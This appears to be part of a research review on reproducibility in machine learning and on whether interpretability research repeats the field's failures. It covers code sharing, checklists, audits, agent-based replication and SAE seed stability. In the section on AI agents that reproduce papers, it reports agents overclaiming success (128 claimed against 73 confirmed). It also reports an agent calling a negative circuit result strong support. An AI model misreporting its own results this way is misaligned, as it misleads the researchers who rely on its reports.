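The areas in this table are not a random sample, so a percentage calculated from them would not be a reliable estimate for other research. Lin explained that he singled out neural ranking because the hype made it especially vulnerable to unwarranted claims, and he cited the medical researcher John Ioannidis's argument that findings in hot fields are less likely to be true. Yang and colleagues avoided picking bad examples by including every paper they could find with a usable score, but they looked only at the collection where Lin had already found a problem. An audit that overturns a field's results is also probably easier to publish than one that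 confirms them. All of this would make the audited areas look worse than machine learning as a whole.

Audits can also be wrong or disagree with each other. A group led by Semenov tested optimisers at the same time as Wen and colleagues and ranked two other optimisers above Muon. Wen and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the Semenov group's smaller batches, which contain less text for each change to the weights. Both rankings could be correct for the conditions each group tested.

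Even with a random sample of areas, the failure rate would depend on what counts as failure. None of the optimisers whose developers had claimed a doubling of speed achieved it, but most of the optimisers in the audit were somewhat faster than AdamW. In domain generalisation, two of eight specialised algorithms had a higher average than ordinary training when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose settings with data from the training domains. When they used data from the test domain instead, five did.

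## Which corrections lasted in machine learning?

Between 2014 and 2024, sharing code went from rare to normal in machine learning, and most researchers already worked with public data. The practices recommended in the audits, such as tuning every baseline and repeating every experiment, spread much less. One possible explanation, which fits most but not all of the record, is that researchers kept the corrections that helped them and dropped the ones that took computing time or eliminated a publishable win.

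### Shared code and data

In 2019 the organisers of NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences, started a reproducibility programme with a code-sharing policy, a checklist for authors, and a challenge for volunteers to reproduce accepted papers. The organisers expected code with any accepted paper that tested a new algorithm, but did not require it. Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*, report that 74.4% of papers had code by the final deadline, compared with less than half the year before.

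The policy probably caused only part of the rise in code sharing. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to read all 56,800 papers that five leading conferences (AAAI, ICLR, ICML, IJCAI and NeurIPS) published from 2014 to 2024. The share of empirical papers with open code rose from 13% to 69%. At NeurIPS it rose by 5.0 percentage points per year before the programme and 4.9 points per year afterwards. Comparing these rates could miss a single jump in 2019, but code sharing was clearly growing before the programme began.

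The share of papers using open data rose from 68% to 91%, but this was less of a correction. Coakley and colleagues counted any paper that used a well-known public dataset, and most machine learning researchers already used one because they had long compared methods on shared benchmarks.

Code counted as open if the paper mentioned a link to it. *Position: More Rigorous Software Engineering Would Improve Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Wolter and Veeramacheneni, 2025) examined the repositories behind such links. Of those from ICML 2024, 95% had a readme file, but only about half had a licence, without which others can legally do little more than view and copy the code. Only 39% listed the software they needed in one of the two standard files, and automated tests were rare. NeurIPS asks authors for a licence and a software list, but its repositories did no better than those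 of the other conferences.

More recently, code sharing may have started to decline. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position: Let's Strengthen Verifiability If We Can't Enforce Reproducibility*, downloaded the repositories linked in papers from five conferences and had a language model check whether they contained code. They report a marked fall in 2025 at all five conferences. The table gives percentages calculated from their counts. "Any code" means code for training or testing a model.

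| Conference | Any code, 2024 | Any code, 2025 | Training code, 2024 | Training code, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVPR | 46 | 44 | 43 | 39 |
| ICCV (2023 instead of 2024) | 48 | 41 | 46 | 35 |
| ICLR | 53 | 53 | 49 | 47 |
| ICML | 44 | 44 | 41 | 39 |
| NeurIPS | 51 | 49 | 47 | 36 |

Training code became less common everywhere, but the share of papers with any code hardly changed at ICLR and ICML.

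These results are compatible with the long rise that Coakley and colleagues found, because their data end in 2024, before the reported fall. The two studies also share only three conferences, since only the newer one covers CVPR and ICCV, which specialise in computer vision. They broadly agree on the years and conferences that both cover. Hicsonmez and colleagues found code for 38% of NeurIPS papers in 2021 and 51% in 2024, and the rise at ICLR appears to have levelled off by 2022 in both studies.

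The levels differ mainly because a link is easier to provide than working code. For ICML 2024, Hicsonmez and colleagues found a probable code link in 79% of papers. They could download a repository for 57% of papers and found training or test code for 44%. Some of the repositories counted as missing held only a short readme file. They also counted theoretical papers, which Coakley and colleagues left out.

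Part of the 2025 fall may reflect timing. Hicsonmez and colleagues looked up citation counts in January 2026. If they downloaded the repositories at about the same time, authors at NeurIPS 2025, which met in December, had had only weeks to release their code. Releases of training code fell most at NeurIPS and at ICCV, which met in October, as this explanation would predict. In a later check, *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) sampled 1,000 NeurIPS 2025 papers and could fully verify what had been released with 687 of them. About 77% of those came with code. Even if none of the other 313 did, the share would be 53%, higher than either NeurIPS figure for 2025 in the table. However, the sample included only papers with a public preprint, whose authors may share more than most, and the search covered code in supplementary files. The evidence for a lasting decline is weak so far.

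Shared infrastructure has not lasted as well as the habit of sharing. Papers with Code, a website that linked papers to their code and ranked published scores on thousands of benchmarks, was a standard reference for researchers until its owner, Meta, closed it in July 2025. The closure did not remove the code, most of which is hosted elsewhere. The rankings were also a limited correction, because they took their scores from papers and so included any weak baselines those papers had used.

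### What the estimate of 64% rests on

Coakley and colleagues estimate that independent researchers could reproduce 28% of empirical papers from 2014 and 64% of those from 2024. They did not rerun any experiments. They took two success rates from an earlier replication study, 86% for papers with open code and data and 33% for papers with open data only, and applied them to each year's papers. In 2024, 64% of papers had both and 27% had only data:

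0.64 × 0.86 + 0.27 × 0.33 ≈ 0.55 + 0.09 = 0.64

The remaining 9% used private data, and the estimates count them as irreproducible. Excluding them would raise the estimates to about 42% for 2014 and 70% for 2024.

The two success rates come from Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*. They chose the ten most cited empirical AI papers from each of 2012, 2014 and 2016, set aside eight that needed unavailable data or special hardware, and spent up to 40 hours on each of the other 22. Seven of these had open code and data, and the researchers reproduced six at least in part. They reproduced five of the 15 that had only data.

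Six out of seven is compatible with a true rate from about 49% to 97%. Replacing 86% in the formula with those two values gives 2024 estimates of 40% and 71%. Even this range holds only if seven highly cited papers from a decade ago resemble a random sample of papers from 2024, which is doubtful.

The definition of success was also generous. A paper counted as partly reproduced if a single experiment gave a consistent result. One such paper, on a honeybee-inspired optimisation algorithm, contained 68 experiments. The researchers completed about eight, and only one agreed with the original. Counting only full successes lowers the rates to five of seven and one of 15, and the same formula then gives about 12% for 2014 and 48% for 2024.

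Other attempts to reproduce papers from open code and data have had mixed results. *CORE-Bench* (2024), a test of AI systems that rerun research code, reports on 28 such attempts from a 2022 reproducibility challenge. Eighteen of them (about 64%) succeeded fully, slightly below the five in seven above, and the other ten succeeded only partially. Gundersen and colleagues also mention a study of eight papers on language processing in which the success rate was only 25%.

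The direction of the trend is much more certain than its size. As long as papers with code are easier to reproduce than papers without it, more sharing should mean more reproducible papers. Gundersen and colleagues found that even incomplete or poorly documented code was usually good enough to reproduce results. But the first researchers to share code may have been the most careful ones. If so, the success rate for papers with code would have fallen as sharing became normal, and the estimate for 2024 would be too high.

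The estimate also does not cover unfair comparisons, such as the one behind DiffRec's reproducible scores. Coakley and colleagues tracked seven items in each paper, including code, data and hardware, but none showed whether the researchers had tuned their baselines or how many times they ran each experiment.

### Independent replication

Before these programmes began, Raff had already tried, over six years, to implement the methods from 255 papers without looking at the authors' code. *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (Raff, 2019) reports that 162 of these attempts (63.5%) succeeded, meaning that his own code confirmed at least 75% of the paper's claims. The longest attempt took four and a half years of occasional work.

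Raff recorded 26 features of each paper and tested which were associated with successful reproduction. The strongest association was with readability, measured by how many times he had to read the paper before he could write the program. Papers that stated their hyperparameters were also reproduced more often. Neither the year of publication nor whether the authors had released their code made a significant difference. The result for released code does not contradict Gundersen and colleagues, because they used the released code and Raff deliberately ignored it.

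Raff wrote to authors about 50 papers. He reproduced 22 of the 26 papers whose authors replied, but only one of the 24 whose authors did not. Authors may be more willing to answer questions about work they know is sound, so the replies may explain only part of the gap. Raff mostly blamed his failures on missing details and rarely suspected that a result was false. He chose many of the papers for a software library he was writing, including some on well-known algorithms that other people had already reproduced, so his success rate may be too high for the field. He reproduced none of the papers that needed a computing cluster, even though he had access to one.

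In the 2019 NeurIPS challenge, volunteers from 73 institutions signed up to reproduce 173 papers, about 12% of those accepted, and the organisers reviewed 84 reports. Participation was highest where a professor had made the challenge a course project. Students received credit for a replication that would have done little for an established researcher's career. Pineau and colleagues thought most of the reports were too detailed to reduce to a score, so the challenge did not produce a success rate for the conference.

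### Checklists and reported settings

Authors used the NeurIPS checklist to report whether their papers included details such as the range of hyperparameters tried, a definition of the error bars and a description of the computing equipment. In 2019, they marked error bars as not applicable for 36% of submissions, although only 9% of all submissions were mainly theoretical. About a third of reviewers found the answers useful. Pineau and colleagues had no conclusive evidence that the programme had improved the papers.

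AAAI and IJCAI introduced checklists in 2021 and ICML in 2023, while ICLR added an optional statement in 2022. Coakley and colleagues compared how fast each of their seven items spread at each conference before and after it made this change. Of the 35 trends, 15 were steeper afterwards. If checklists made no difference, about half would be steeper by chance, and there would be 15 or more 84% of the time (p = 0.84), so there is no sign that checklists sped up the general improvement.

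This test could easily miss a modest effect. ICML had only two years of data after its checklist, and use of open data had little room left to grow. At NeurIPS, which has the longest record, five of the seven trends became steeper, but chance alone would produce at least that many about 23% of the time.

Hardware reporting was the clear exception. The share of papers describing their computing equipment began to rise faster at all five conferences, and at NeurIPS the yearly increase went from 0.8 to 11.7 percentage points. Authors can provide this information in one sentence, and it is unlikely to lower a reviewer's opinion of their result. Its value for reproducibility is less certain. Neither Raff nor Gundersen and colleagues found that it mattered much, but when Hochlehnert and colleagues retested language models, changing the computing cluster moved some models' scores by several points.

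Descriptions of the experimental setup, including hyperparameters, improved slowly, by about 1.2 points a year before 2019 and 1.3 afterwards. Even a complete list of a paper's final settings does not show how much effort went into the baseline, and recommender papers rarely documented that effort.

### Published refutations

Machine learning conferences have no routine way to correct a paper after accepting it. The largest conferences generally have no editorial board that could remove a flawed paper or attach a correction, and they cannot compel its authors to withdraw it. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track*, proposed that conferences review and publish criticism of earlier papers and give the criticised authors a role in the review.

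They describe several cases in which criticism had little effect. One researcher found that the developers of a new optimiser had compared it with a badly tuned baseline, but he reported this only on Twitter because he thought the field would not value a paper about it. A critique of a famous paper on adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a model) appeared in *Distill*, a peer-reviewed online journal, and has about 2% as many citations as the original. Researchers have cited Doc2Vec, a 2014 method for representing documents as lists of numbers, nearly 14,000 times. Its second author has publicly said that the first author's results were not reproducible, but a reader would have to piece this together from comments scattered across the internet.

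Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that they rely partly on anecdotes and that the other side may have a different account. They were also involved in several of the disputes themselves. Refutations that cover a whole area do get published. The audits of reinforcement learning and GANs appeared at leading conferences, probably because comparing many methods at once is substantial research in its own right. A short paper that corrects one earlier paper is harder to publish.

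The closest thing to the proposed track so far came in 2026, when NeurIPS made the reproducibility challenge an official part of the conference. *MLRC 2026* invites papers that test published claims, including papers that fail to reproduce them. It is unclear whether the proposal influenced this decision, and the new track has a narrower purpose. Schaeffer and colleagues had avoided the word "reproducibility" because a result can be reproducible and still support a misleading conclusion. The NeurIPS call for papers covers tests of whether claims hold more generally and studies of groups of related papers, so audits like those of metric learning would fit. It is less clear whether a critique of one unfair comparison would fit if the numbers reproduce perfectly.

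### AI systems that reproduce papers

Raff's experience shows how much skilled labour replication takes, and AI agents, which can write and run programs on their own, may reduce it. *CORE-Bench* tests the easiest version of the task, rerunning code that already works, and recent models score close to the maximum. *PaperBench*, from 2025, is much harder because agents have to replicate 20 papers from ICML 2024 without the authors' code.

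Salunkhe and colleagues tested agents on 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, giving them whatever each paper's authors had released. For each paper, they chose one central result, an acceptable margin of error and a computing budget in advance. A separate language model then checked the logs to see whether the agent had really produced the number. The table shows the success rate of the best of four agents in each group.

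| What the authors released | Papers reproduced |
|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | 41% |
| Code and data | 27% |
| No code, but public data | 15% |

Failed attempts used only 29% of their computing budget on average, so computing power was rarely the obstacle. In 63 of the 400 runs, the agent wrote its own version of the method and never checked any part of it against the paper's numbers. A run cost about $12 on average, and each confirmed reproduction cost $66.

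These rates are probably well below what the best systems of late 2026 could achieve, because the experiment left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models to save money. No human attempted the same papers on the same machines, so some failures may be due to the paper rather than the agent. The agents' own reports were unreliable, claiming 128 successes when the checks confirmed 73. One agent, MiniMax-M2.7, claimed 43 and had 10 confirmed.

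A far larger public challenge in 2026 aimed to reproduce the major claims of every paper at that year's ICML, as described in *Reproducing ICML 2026*, Hugging Face's guide for the participating agents. According to a summary of Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, 1,221 people used coding agents to examine 2,226 papers in 19 days. Automated judges found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers and counted 266 (12%) as fully reproduced. In 23%, at least one claim was falsified or contested.

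The 23% is not an error rate for the conference, because some files were missing, many tests were smaller than the original experiments, and different teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers. Salunkhe and colleagues note that the organisers rechecked every claimed falsification. Even so, agents covered almost nine times as many papers in under three weeks as Raff had in six years.

Most of this work checks a paper's own numbers rather than the strength of its baselines. An agent could also tune the baselines, but tuning takes computing time as well as labour.

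### Did researchers keep what helped them?

For each correction, the table shows the burden or benefit to authors and what happened to the correction. The entries in the middle column are judgements, not measurements.

| Correction | Cost or benefit to the authors | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing code | Some work, perhaps more citations | Became normal by 2024 |
| Using open data | Saves collecting new data | Nearly universal |
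| Stating the hardware | One sentence | Spread quickly after checklists |
| Repeating training runs | Computing time | Partial and uneven |
| Tuning baselines | Computing time and a smaller reported gain | Audits kept finding weak baselines |
| Replicating other people's papers | Much work for little credit | Mostly students and volunteers, now with agents |
| Refuting a single paper | Little credit and a possible dispute | Often informal, with a new track in 2026 |

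The pattern fits the explanation well, but the evidence that sharing code benefits authors is only a correlation. Hicsonmez and colleagues found that, on average, papers with code had more than twice as many citations as papers without it. Code may attract citations, but well-known research groups may also share more code and receive more citations anyway.

Some cases fit this explanation less well. A researcher can create a list of required software with one command, yet most repositories lack one. Researchers evidently often skip even easy work when the benefit goes to somebody else. Companies have the most to lose from openness, but since 2018 papers with authors from industry have more often been the better documented ones, although the difference over the whole decade was not statistically significant. Coakley and colleagues suggest that companies now publish mainly the work that no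 longer gives them an advantage. That would be consistent with the explanation, but it is a guess.

The statistical tools from Agarwal and colleagues are a more interesting exception, because they often lead to weaker claims but still spread quickly in reinforcement learning. They also let researchers learn more from a few runs and came as free software. DomainBed, the shared testbed for domain generalisation, similarly saved its users the work of building a fair comparison. Corrections that shrink a researcher's claimed gain can apparently spread if they also save the researcher work.

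Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and a story about incentives is easy to fit to outcomes that are already known. Cheaper AI agents could provide a better test. If researchers neglected baselines mainly because tuning them took too much work, well-tuned baselines should become common as agents take over that work. If they neglected them because a strong baseline makes a new method look worse, agents will make little difference unless reviewers start asking for the baseline results.

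## How closely does interpretability resemble the rest of machine learning?

Interpretability researchers will probably repeat machine learning's failures to the extent that they work under the same conditions. They share many of those conditions, including the conferences, the software and the reward for new methods. The biggest difference is that machine learning researchers usually compare methods by their scores on a shared benchmark, while interpretability researchers have no agreed score for how well an explanation describes a network.

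### Shared people, tools and incentives

Research on the inner workings of language models comes from two communities. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes the first, researchers in language processing who began analysing neural networks in about 2016 and published at that field's conferences. The second began by studying networks that classify images. Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" for this work in 2020, and the researchers around him turned to language models in 2021. Some people who joined them came from outside machine learning, often because they feared that language models could threaten humanity's survival and hoped that understanding the models would reduce the danger.

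The two communities have since moved closer to each other and to the rest of machine learning. Mechanistic researchers now publish at the large machine learning conferences. Researchers at universities such as Oxford and MIT and at companies such as Anthropic wrote *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

Submissions to NeurIPS rose from 1,420 in 2013 to 21,575 in 2025, according to *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026). In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) suspect that such rapid growth leaves too few experienced reviewers, and that newer reviewers are more likely to demand a novel design and to miss subtle errors. They think this demand for novelty may be why many papers credit a complicated new model for gains that came from tuning.

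Interpretability has also had a rush of newcomers. Popular tutorials often start their reading lists in 2021 or 2022, according to Saphra and Wiegreffe, so a new researcher may never come across older methods that would make good baselines. Fashions also spread quickly. After Anthropic published promising results with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in 2023, at least 11 follow-ups appeared in 2024.

Many interpretability experiments take little time and compute to rerun. Bai and colleagues built an AI agent that reviews research by running its code, and chose mechanistic interpretability as the test case partly because rerunning experiments can directly test the field's claims. Three of the researchers checked 30 projects by hand, which took 2.2 hours per project on average. By comparison, Musgrave and colleagues had to train 200 networks to tune a single metric learning loss on a single dataset.

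More than 90% of the 30 projects had at least one reproducibility fault. AI agents had produced 20 of the projects, and a project failed if any one of three automated reviews found a fault, even one as minor as needlessly repeated code. The figure is therefore not a failure rate for published research. But some of the human-written projects had more serious gaps. One proposed a way to make a language model forget a concept, but was missing the code for the experiments that tested whether the model had really forgotten it. Missing tests of statistical significance were among the most common faults.

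Rerunning an interpretability analysis takes little compute, but it normally uses the same trained model, so it doesn't show whether the result would hold in another one. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, point out that most studies of circuits examine one model, often at a single point in its training. When researchers find a circuit in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, they usually don't know whether it would exist in a copy trained with a different seed. To find out, they would have to train the model again, which takes far more compute than repeating the analysis.

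### When the explanation is the result

Lipton and Steinhardt complained in 2018 that machine learning papers often present speculation as explanation. They gave the example of batch normalisation, a popular technique that rescales the numbers inside a network during training. The paper that introduced it said it works by reducing "internal covariate shift", meaning changes in the distribution of a network's activations as training proceeds. The paper never said how to measure those changes, and later work suggested the explanation may be wrong. By then, other researchers were repeating it as a well-known fact.

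The mistaken explanation of batch normalisation did little practical harm, since engineers could use the technique whatever the reason for its success. A similar mistake is more serious in interpretability, where the explanation is the main result. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) describes a 2021 study of BERT in which researchers looked for the sentences that most strongly activated a single neuron. They found a convincing pattern, but in a different dataset the neuron responded most to other kinds of sentences. A researcher who had stopped after the first dataset would have published a false account of what the neuron does, without producing a useful technique.

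Loose vocabulary makes such errors harder to notice. Lipton and Steinhardt list "interpretability" among words with several meanings, which can make two papers seem to discuss the same thing when they don't. Saphra and Wiegreffe found four uses of "mechanistic", ranging from research that identifies causes inside a network to any interpretability research at all. These differences matter when judging evidence. Barez and colleagues stress that it is much weaker to show that a change inside a model alters its behaviour than to identify the mechanism behind that behaviour. For example, cutting a car's fuel line stops the car but doesn't show how the engine works.

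Lipton and Steinhardt picked examples from their own papers and those of established researchers. They did not measure how common these habits were, and they only speculated that the problem was growing. They also offered a useful test, asking whether the author would rely on an explanation to make predictions or to get a system working. An interpretability researcher can apply this test by writing down, before running the experiment, what a proposed circuit should do with a new kind of input.

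### Forums, verbal claims and closed models

Interpretability differs from most of machine learning in where its findings appear. Until mid-2023, researchers shared most mechanistic interpretability work on blogs, on forums such as LessWrong, in chat groups or at invitation-only workshops. Some opposed formal publication because they thought it would speed up the development of dangerous AI. Saphra and Wiegreffe say many researchers in natural language processing did not know this work existed.

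Much interpretability research still appears without peer review. In their survey, Barez and colleagues print references to peer-reviewed papers and books in orange, and those to preprints, workshop papers, company reports and blog posts in green. They advise readers to treat the green sources with caution but not to assume they are worse, since leading organisations may have reviewed them carefully in-house.

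The lack of peer review probably matters less than it seems. The neural recommenders that lost to older methods came from peer-reviewed papers at leading conferences. But reviewers can point authors to earlier work they missed. Yonatan Belinkov, a specialist in language processing, complained in 2023 that a new paper on controlling models through their internal representations had ignored about five years of research, including better baselines. Hendrycks co-wrote the paper, so critics of mechanistic interpretability have had the same trouble with older literature.

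Many interpretability claims are also verbal, such as the claim that a component copies names or detects sarcasm. Researchers often attach numbers to these claims but seldom agree on how large the numbers must be to support them, whereas in a benchmark comparison everyone can see which score is higher. In one project that Bai and colleagues examined, an AI agent tried to confirm a known circuit in a language model. On its own, the circuit retained −4.2% of the model's performance, meaning it leaned slightly towards the wrong answer. The agent still wrote that the result "strongly supports" the hypothesis. Few human researchers would claim that, but they could reasonably disagree about whether 60% is enough.

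Interpretability claims about closed models are also harder to check than benchmark scores. Anyone with an account can send benchmark questions to a closed language model and score its answers. To check a claim about the model's features or circuits, a researcher needs to read and change its activations, and Barez and colleagues note that this access is often unavailable. Outsiders could repeat the SAE experiment on GPT-4 only if OpenAI gave them access. They can try the same method on a model with downloadable weights, but a different result there would not refute the original one.

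Finally, fewer people depend on interpretability results, so a wrong account of a circuit may affect nobody. Barez and colleagues write that many researchers assume that understanding a model makes it safer, and that this assumption is largely untested. Practical demand may be growing, since Biderman and colleagues say that companies' needs already strongly influence mainstream mechanistic work. They see this as both good and bad, because companies mostly want to know why a finished model gave a certain answer, while a scientist would also want to know why training produced that behaviour.

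### Can a field without benchmarks correct itself?

These differences raise the serious objection that the comparison with machine learning is too favorable to interpretability. A weak experiment in machine learning does limited harm if the method is later tested on a public benchmark. Researchers who adopt a useless method will see no improvement in their scores and will eventually drop it, however convincing the original paper was. The field can therefore progress even if many papers rest on too few runs. In interpretability, researchers can build on an attractive but false account of a group of neurons for years without any score getting worse. Machine learning's loose statistics were tolerable only because benchmarks caught the mistakes, and interpretability researchers who copy them lack that check.

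Plausible results can easily mislead researchers. In 2017, Jonas and Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to the 6502, a simple computer processor that engineers understand completely. They disabled parts of it and looked for patterns in its activity, much as interpretability researchers do with neural networks. The results looked reasonable but did not show how the processor works. Jonas and Kording could tell only because they already understood the processor, and nobody has that understanding of a large language model.

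*Data Science at the Singularity* (Donoho, 2023) gives a reason to take benchmarks seriously. Donoho, a statistician, attributes machine learning's rapid progress to three practices. Researchers share their data, share code that others can rerun exactly, and compete in challenges for the best score on a defined task. When a field has all three, a researcher can rerun and modify another team's experiment within minutes of hearing about it, which Donoho calls "frictionless reproducibility". In Donoho's view, a field that shares data and code but has no challenges is stuck. Without a defined task, its researchers can publish what they noticed in the data, but others have no score to reproduce and try to beat. Much of interpretability fits that description. Donoho argues mostly from examples and long experience, though, and does not measure how fast fields progress with and without challenges.

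Moritz Hardt, who studies benchmarks, is more surprised that they worked. He writes in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an article for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, that benchmarks "shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did." He points out that statisticians would have locked the test data away, while machine learning researchers put it on the internet and reused it constantly.

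Evidence for this comes from experiments such as ImageNot, described in the institute's *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. Researchers built a dataset with the same size and number of classes as ImageNet but otherwise as different from it as possible. They chose images from the web only by the text around them, so many of the labels were wrong. When they trained well-known image networks on this data from scratch, the networks ranked in exactly the same order as on ImageNet, and each improved on earlier ones by the same relative amount. Accuracies do not carry over between datasets in this way. Hardt concludes that the reliable result of a benchmark is its ranking of models. This agrees with what Recht and colleagues found when they collected new test images for ImageNet.

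But standard datasets and scores did not prevent the failures in metric learning and rating prediction. This is probably because the famous ImageNet networks were far apart in accuracy and many groups worked hard on each of them, while in the audited areas the real differences were often small and in many cases nobody had tried to make the baseline perform as well as it could. A benchmark seems good at confirming large improvements but poor at exposing small ones that are false.

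Even there, having a measure of accuracy that everyone accepted helped Musgrave and colleagues rerun old loss functions and show that the gains were smaller than reported. Someone who wants to audit ten explanations of a circuit must first persuade other researchers to accept a way of judging them. So the objection is right that false findings should last longer in interpretability, but it overstates how well machine learning was protected against them.

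The protection may also be weakening. Hardt notes that developers train language models on huge amounts of web text, so one model may do better than another only because its training data looked more like the test. Rankings that combine many tasks are also less stable, and adding a few weak models can change the order of the best ones.

Fast, careless research is also easier to defend where scores exist. Some early readers of Lipton and Steinhardt compared such research to the way neural networks learn, in which many quick, inaccurate steps often work better than a few exact ones. A famous 2012 paper on ImageNet, for instance, combined several techniques without testing each one separately. Some later proved unnecessary, but the improvement was so large that waiting for those tests may not have been worthwhile. This defence works only if researchers can tell which steps are improvements,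 so without a score, many quick steps may not add up to progress.

### Can interpretability create its own scores?

Researchers could test interpretability methods on models whose workings they already know. Donoho describes a similar approach in a medical statistics contest. The organisers generated artificial data containing hidden groups of patients, and more than 100 competitors tried to recover the groups. Because the organisers had created the data, they could score every entry against the true groups.

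In interpretability, the equivalent is a small network that researchers have made to follow a particular algorithm. They can't be certain which algorithm a network learned through ordinary training, but a network forced to learn a chosen one may no longer resemble an ordinary network. Success on such networks is therefore good evidence that an interpretability method can work, but weaker evidence that it works on a large language model.

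Interpretability methods can also be scored on practical tasks. Hendrycks and Hiscott report that when Google DeepMind's researchers tested whether SAEs could help detect harmful intent in users' requests, the SAEs did worse than a simple baseline. DeepMind then gave work on SAEs a lower priority, much as machine learning researchers abandon a method that does not improve their scores. However, success at a practical task would show only that a method is useful, not that it explains how the model works.

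Interpretability has had similar problems of its own. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly matter most to a classifier, were once the dominant interpretability method in computer vision. Hendrycks and Hiscott cite a test in which some maps barely changed when researchers replaced layers of the network with random values, so those maps could not have shown what the network had learned. In language processing, many probes appeared to find more information in random embeddings than in trained ones. Olah introduced the word "mechanistic" to separate the study of circuits from saliency maps, which were attracting criticism at the time. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, mechanistic researchers then repeated many debates that language-processing researchers had already had, including whether a correlation is enough to support an explanation.

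Hendrycks and Hiscott go further, saying that no finding in this line of research has stood the test of time. That conclusion is too strong, because it rests on a handful of cases they chose for having disappointed people. Hendrycks also helped to develop representation engineering, the alternative that the article recommends. Saphra and Wiegreffe give some evidence of improvement. Mechanistic researchers who interpret a model's attention, which controls how it combines information from different words, have backed up their results with causal tests more often than earlier researchers did. Supporters of the mechanistic approach also reject the charge that they merely rediscovered old methods. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), they argue that detailed accounts of mechanisms give a deeper understanding of models.

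### What the comparison predicts

If interpretability resembles the audited areas of machine learning, its researchers should run into four problems. The table gives the reason to expect each problem and the kind of evidence that would count against that expectation.

| Reason | Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers often study one model or one training run | Many features and circuits change with the seed | Most findings recur across several seeds |
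| A new method earns more credit than a strong baseline | Simple methods, properly tuned, match many new ones | New methods keep their lead when independent researchers tune the baselines |
| Researchers often report a score without a random control | Random or untrained networks do well on some popular scores | Trained networks score far higher than random ones |
| Careful checks take computing time and can weaken a claim | Cheap controls spread, while expensive ones remain rare | Most new papers include the expensive checks too |

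The prediction about random networks is partly hindsight, because saliency maps and probes had already failed in this way. It is a fairer test for newer methods such as SAEs, whose developers could have learned from those failures.

Some of the four predictions would be better evidence than others that machine learning is the right reference class. Psychologists and neuroscientists also get unstable results from small samples, so instability alone would fit a comparison with their fields too. Weak baselines would be stronger evidence, because they are typical of a field where researchers build their reputations by proposing methods.

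The fourth prediction depends on the resources a check requires. Training a probe on random activations takes little extra work, and many groups can afford to retrain an SAE with another seed, but not to train several copies of a large language model. If resources are the main obstacle, the first two checks should become common well before the third. If researchers avoid even those two, the more likely reason is that they don't want a weaker result.

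The audits usually found that a gain was smaller than reported, and less often that there was none. By analogy, most interpretability methods should detect something real, but less than their developers claimed. If most findings instead reflect nothing real, or if false ones are still accepted many years after the evidence against them appears, interpretability is doing worse than machine learning did, and a likely reason would be its lack of benchmarks.

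## Do interpretability findings depend on the random seed?

Retraining a reinforcement learning agent with a new seed can change its score a lot, whereas retraining a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can change the features it finds while hardly changing its score. This is harder to notice because the features are the result, and no metric gets worse when they change. Since 2025, researchers have found that features, circuits and the apparent effects of fine-tuning vary a lot from run to run, as expected from the comparison with machine learning. However, the features that contribute most to reconstructing a model's activations are fairly stable.

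### How two dictionaries can fit the same activations

An SAE's rewriting of a model's activations has two steps:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here h is the list of the model's activations at one layer. The encoder, W_enc, turns h into z, a much longer list with one number per feature, and σ sets most of those numbers to zero and leaves none negative. The decoder, W_dec, holds one direction per feature. Multiplying each direction by its number in z and adding the results gives ĥ, the reconstruction. The terms b_enc and b_dec are learned constants. Training minimises

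L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + α R(z)

The first part is the squared reconstruction error. In the older ReLU design, R(z) is the sum of the numbers in z, and α sets how strongly training pushes them towards zero. In the popular TopK design, σ keeps only the k largest numbers, for example 64, so it needs no penalty.

This loss rewards accurate and sparse reconstruction, and different directions can do equally well. Suppose an activation is (1, 2). One SAE has the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) and reconstructs it as 1 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0, 1). Another has (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6) and reconstructs it as 2.2 × (0.6, 0.8) + 0.4 × (−0.8, 0.6). Both reconstructions are exact. If both SAEs are TopK with k = 2, their losses are identical. The ReLU penalty would be lower for the second, because its coefficients add up to 2.6 instead of 3, and such small differences may be one reason why ReLU SAEs are more stable.

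*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) found that SAEs in practice can also reconstruct well without learning the same features. The researchers trained SAEs on the language model Gemma-2-2B with different amounts of text and compared them with one trained on 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words). With 50 million tokens, reconstruction was nearly as good, but only 29% of the features matched under a strict test. With 5 million, reconstruction was still only modestly worse, and 2% matched. The researchers varied the amount of data and not just the seed, so these percentages do not measure seed dependence. They do show that a good reconstruction score is weak evidence that another run would find the same features.

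### Matching features between dictionaries

The order of features in a dictionary is arbitrary, so researchers have to match features before counting how many recur. They usually compare directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. For vectors of length one, it equals the dot product. The table gives the similarities in the example above.

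| | (0.6, 0.8) | (−0.8, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.6 | −0.8 |
| (0, 1) | 0.8 | 0.6 |

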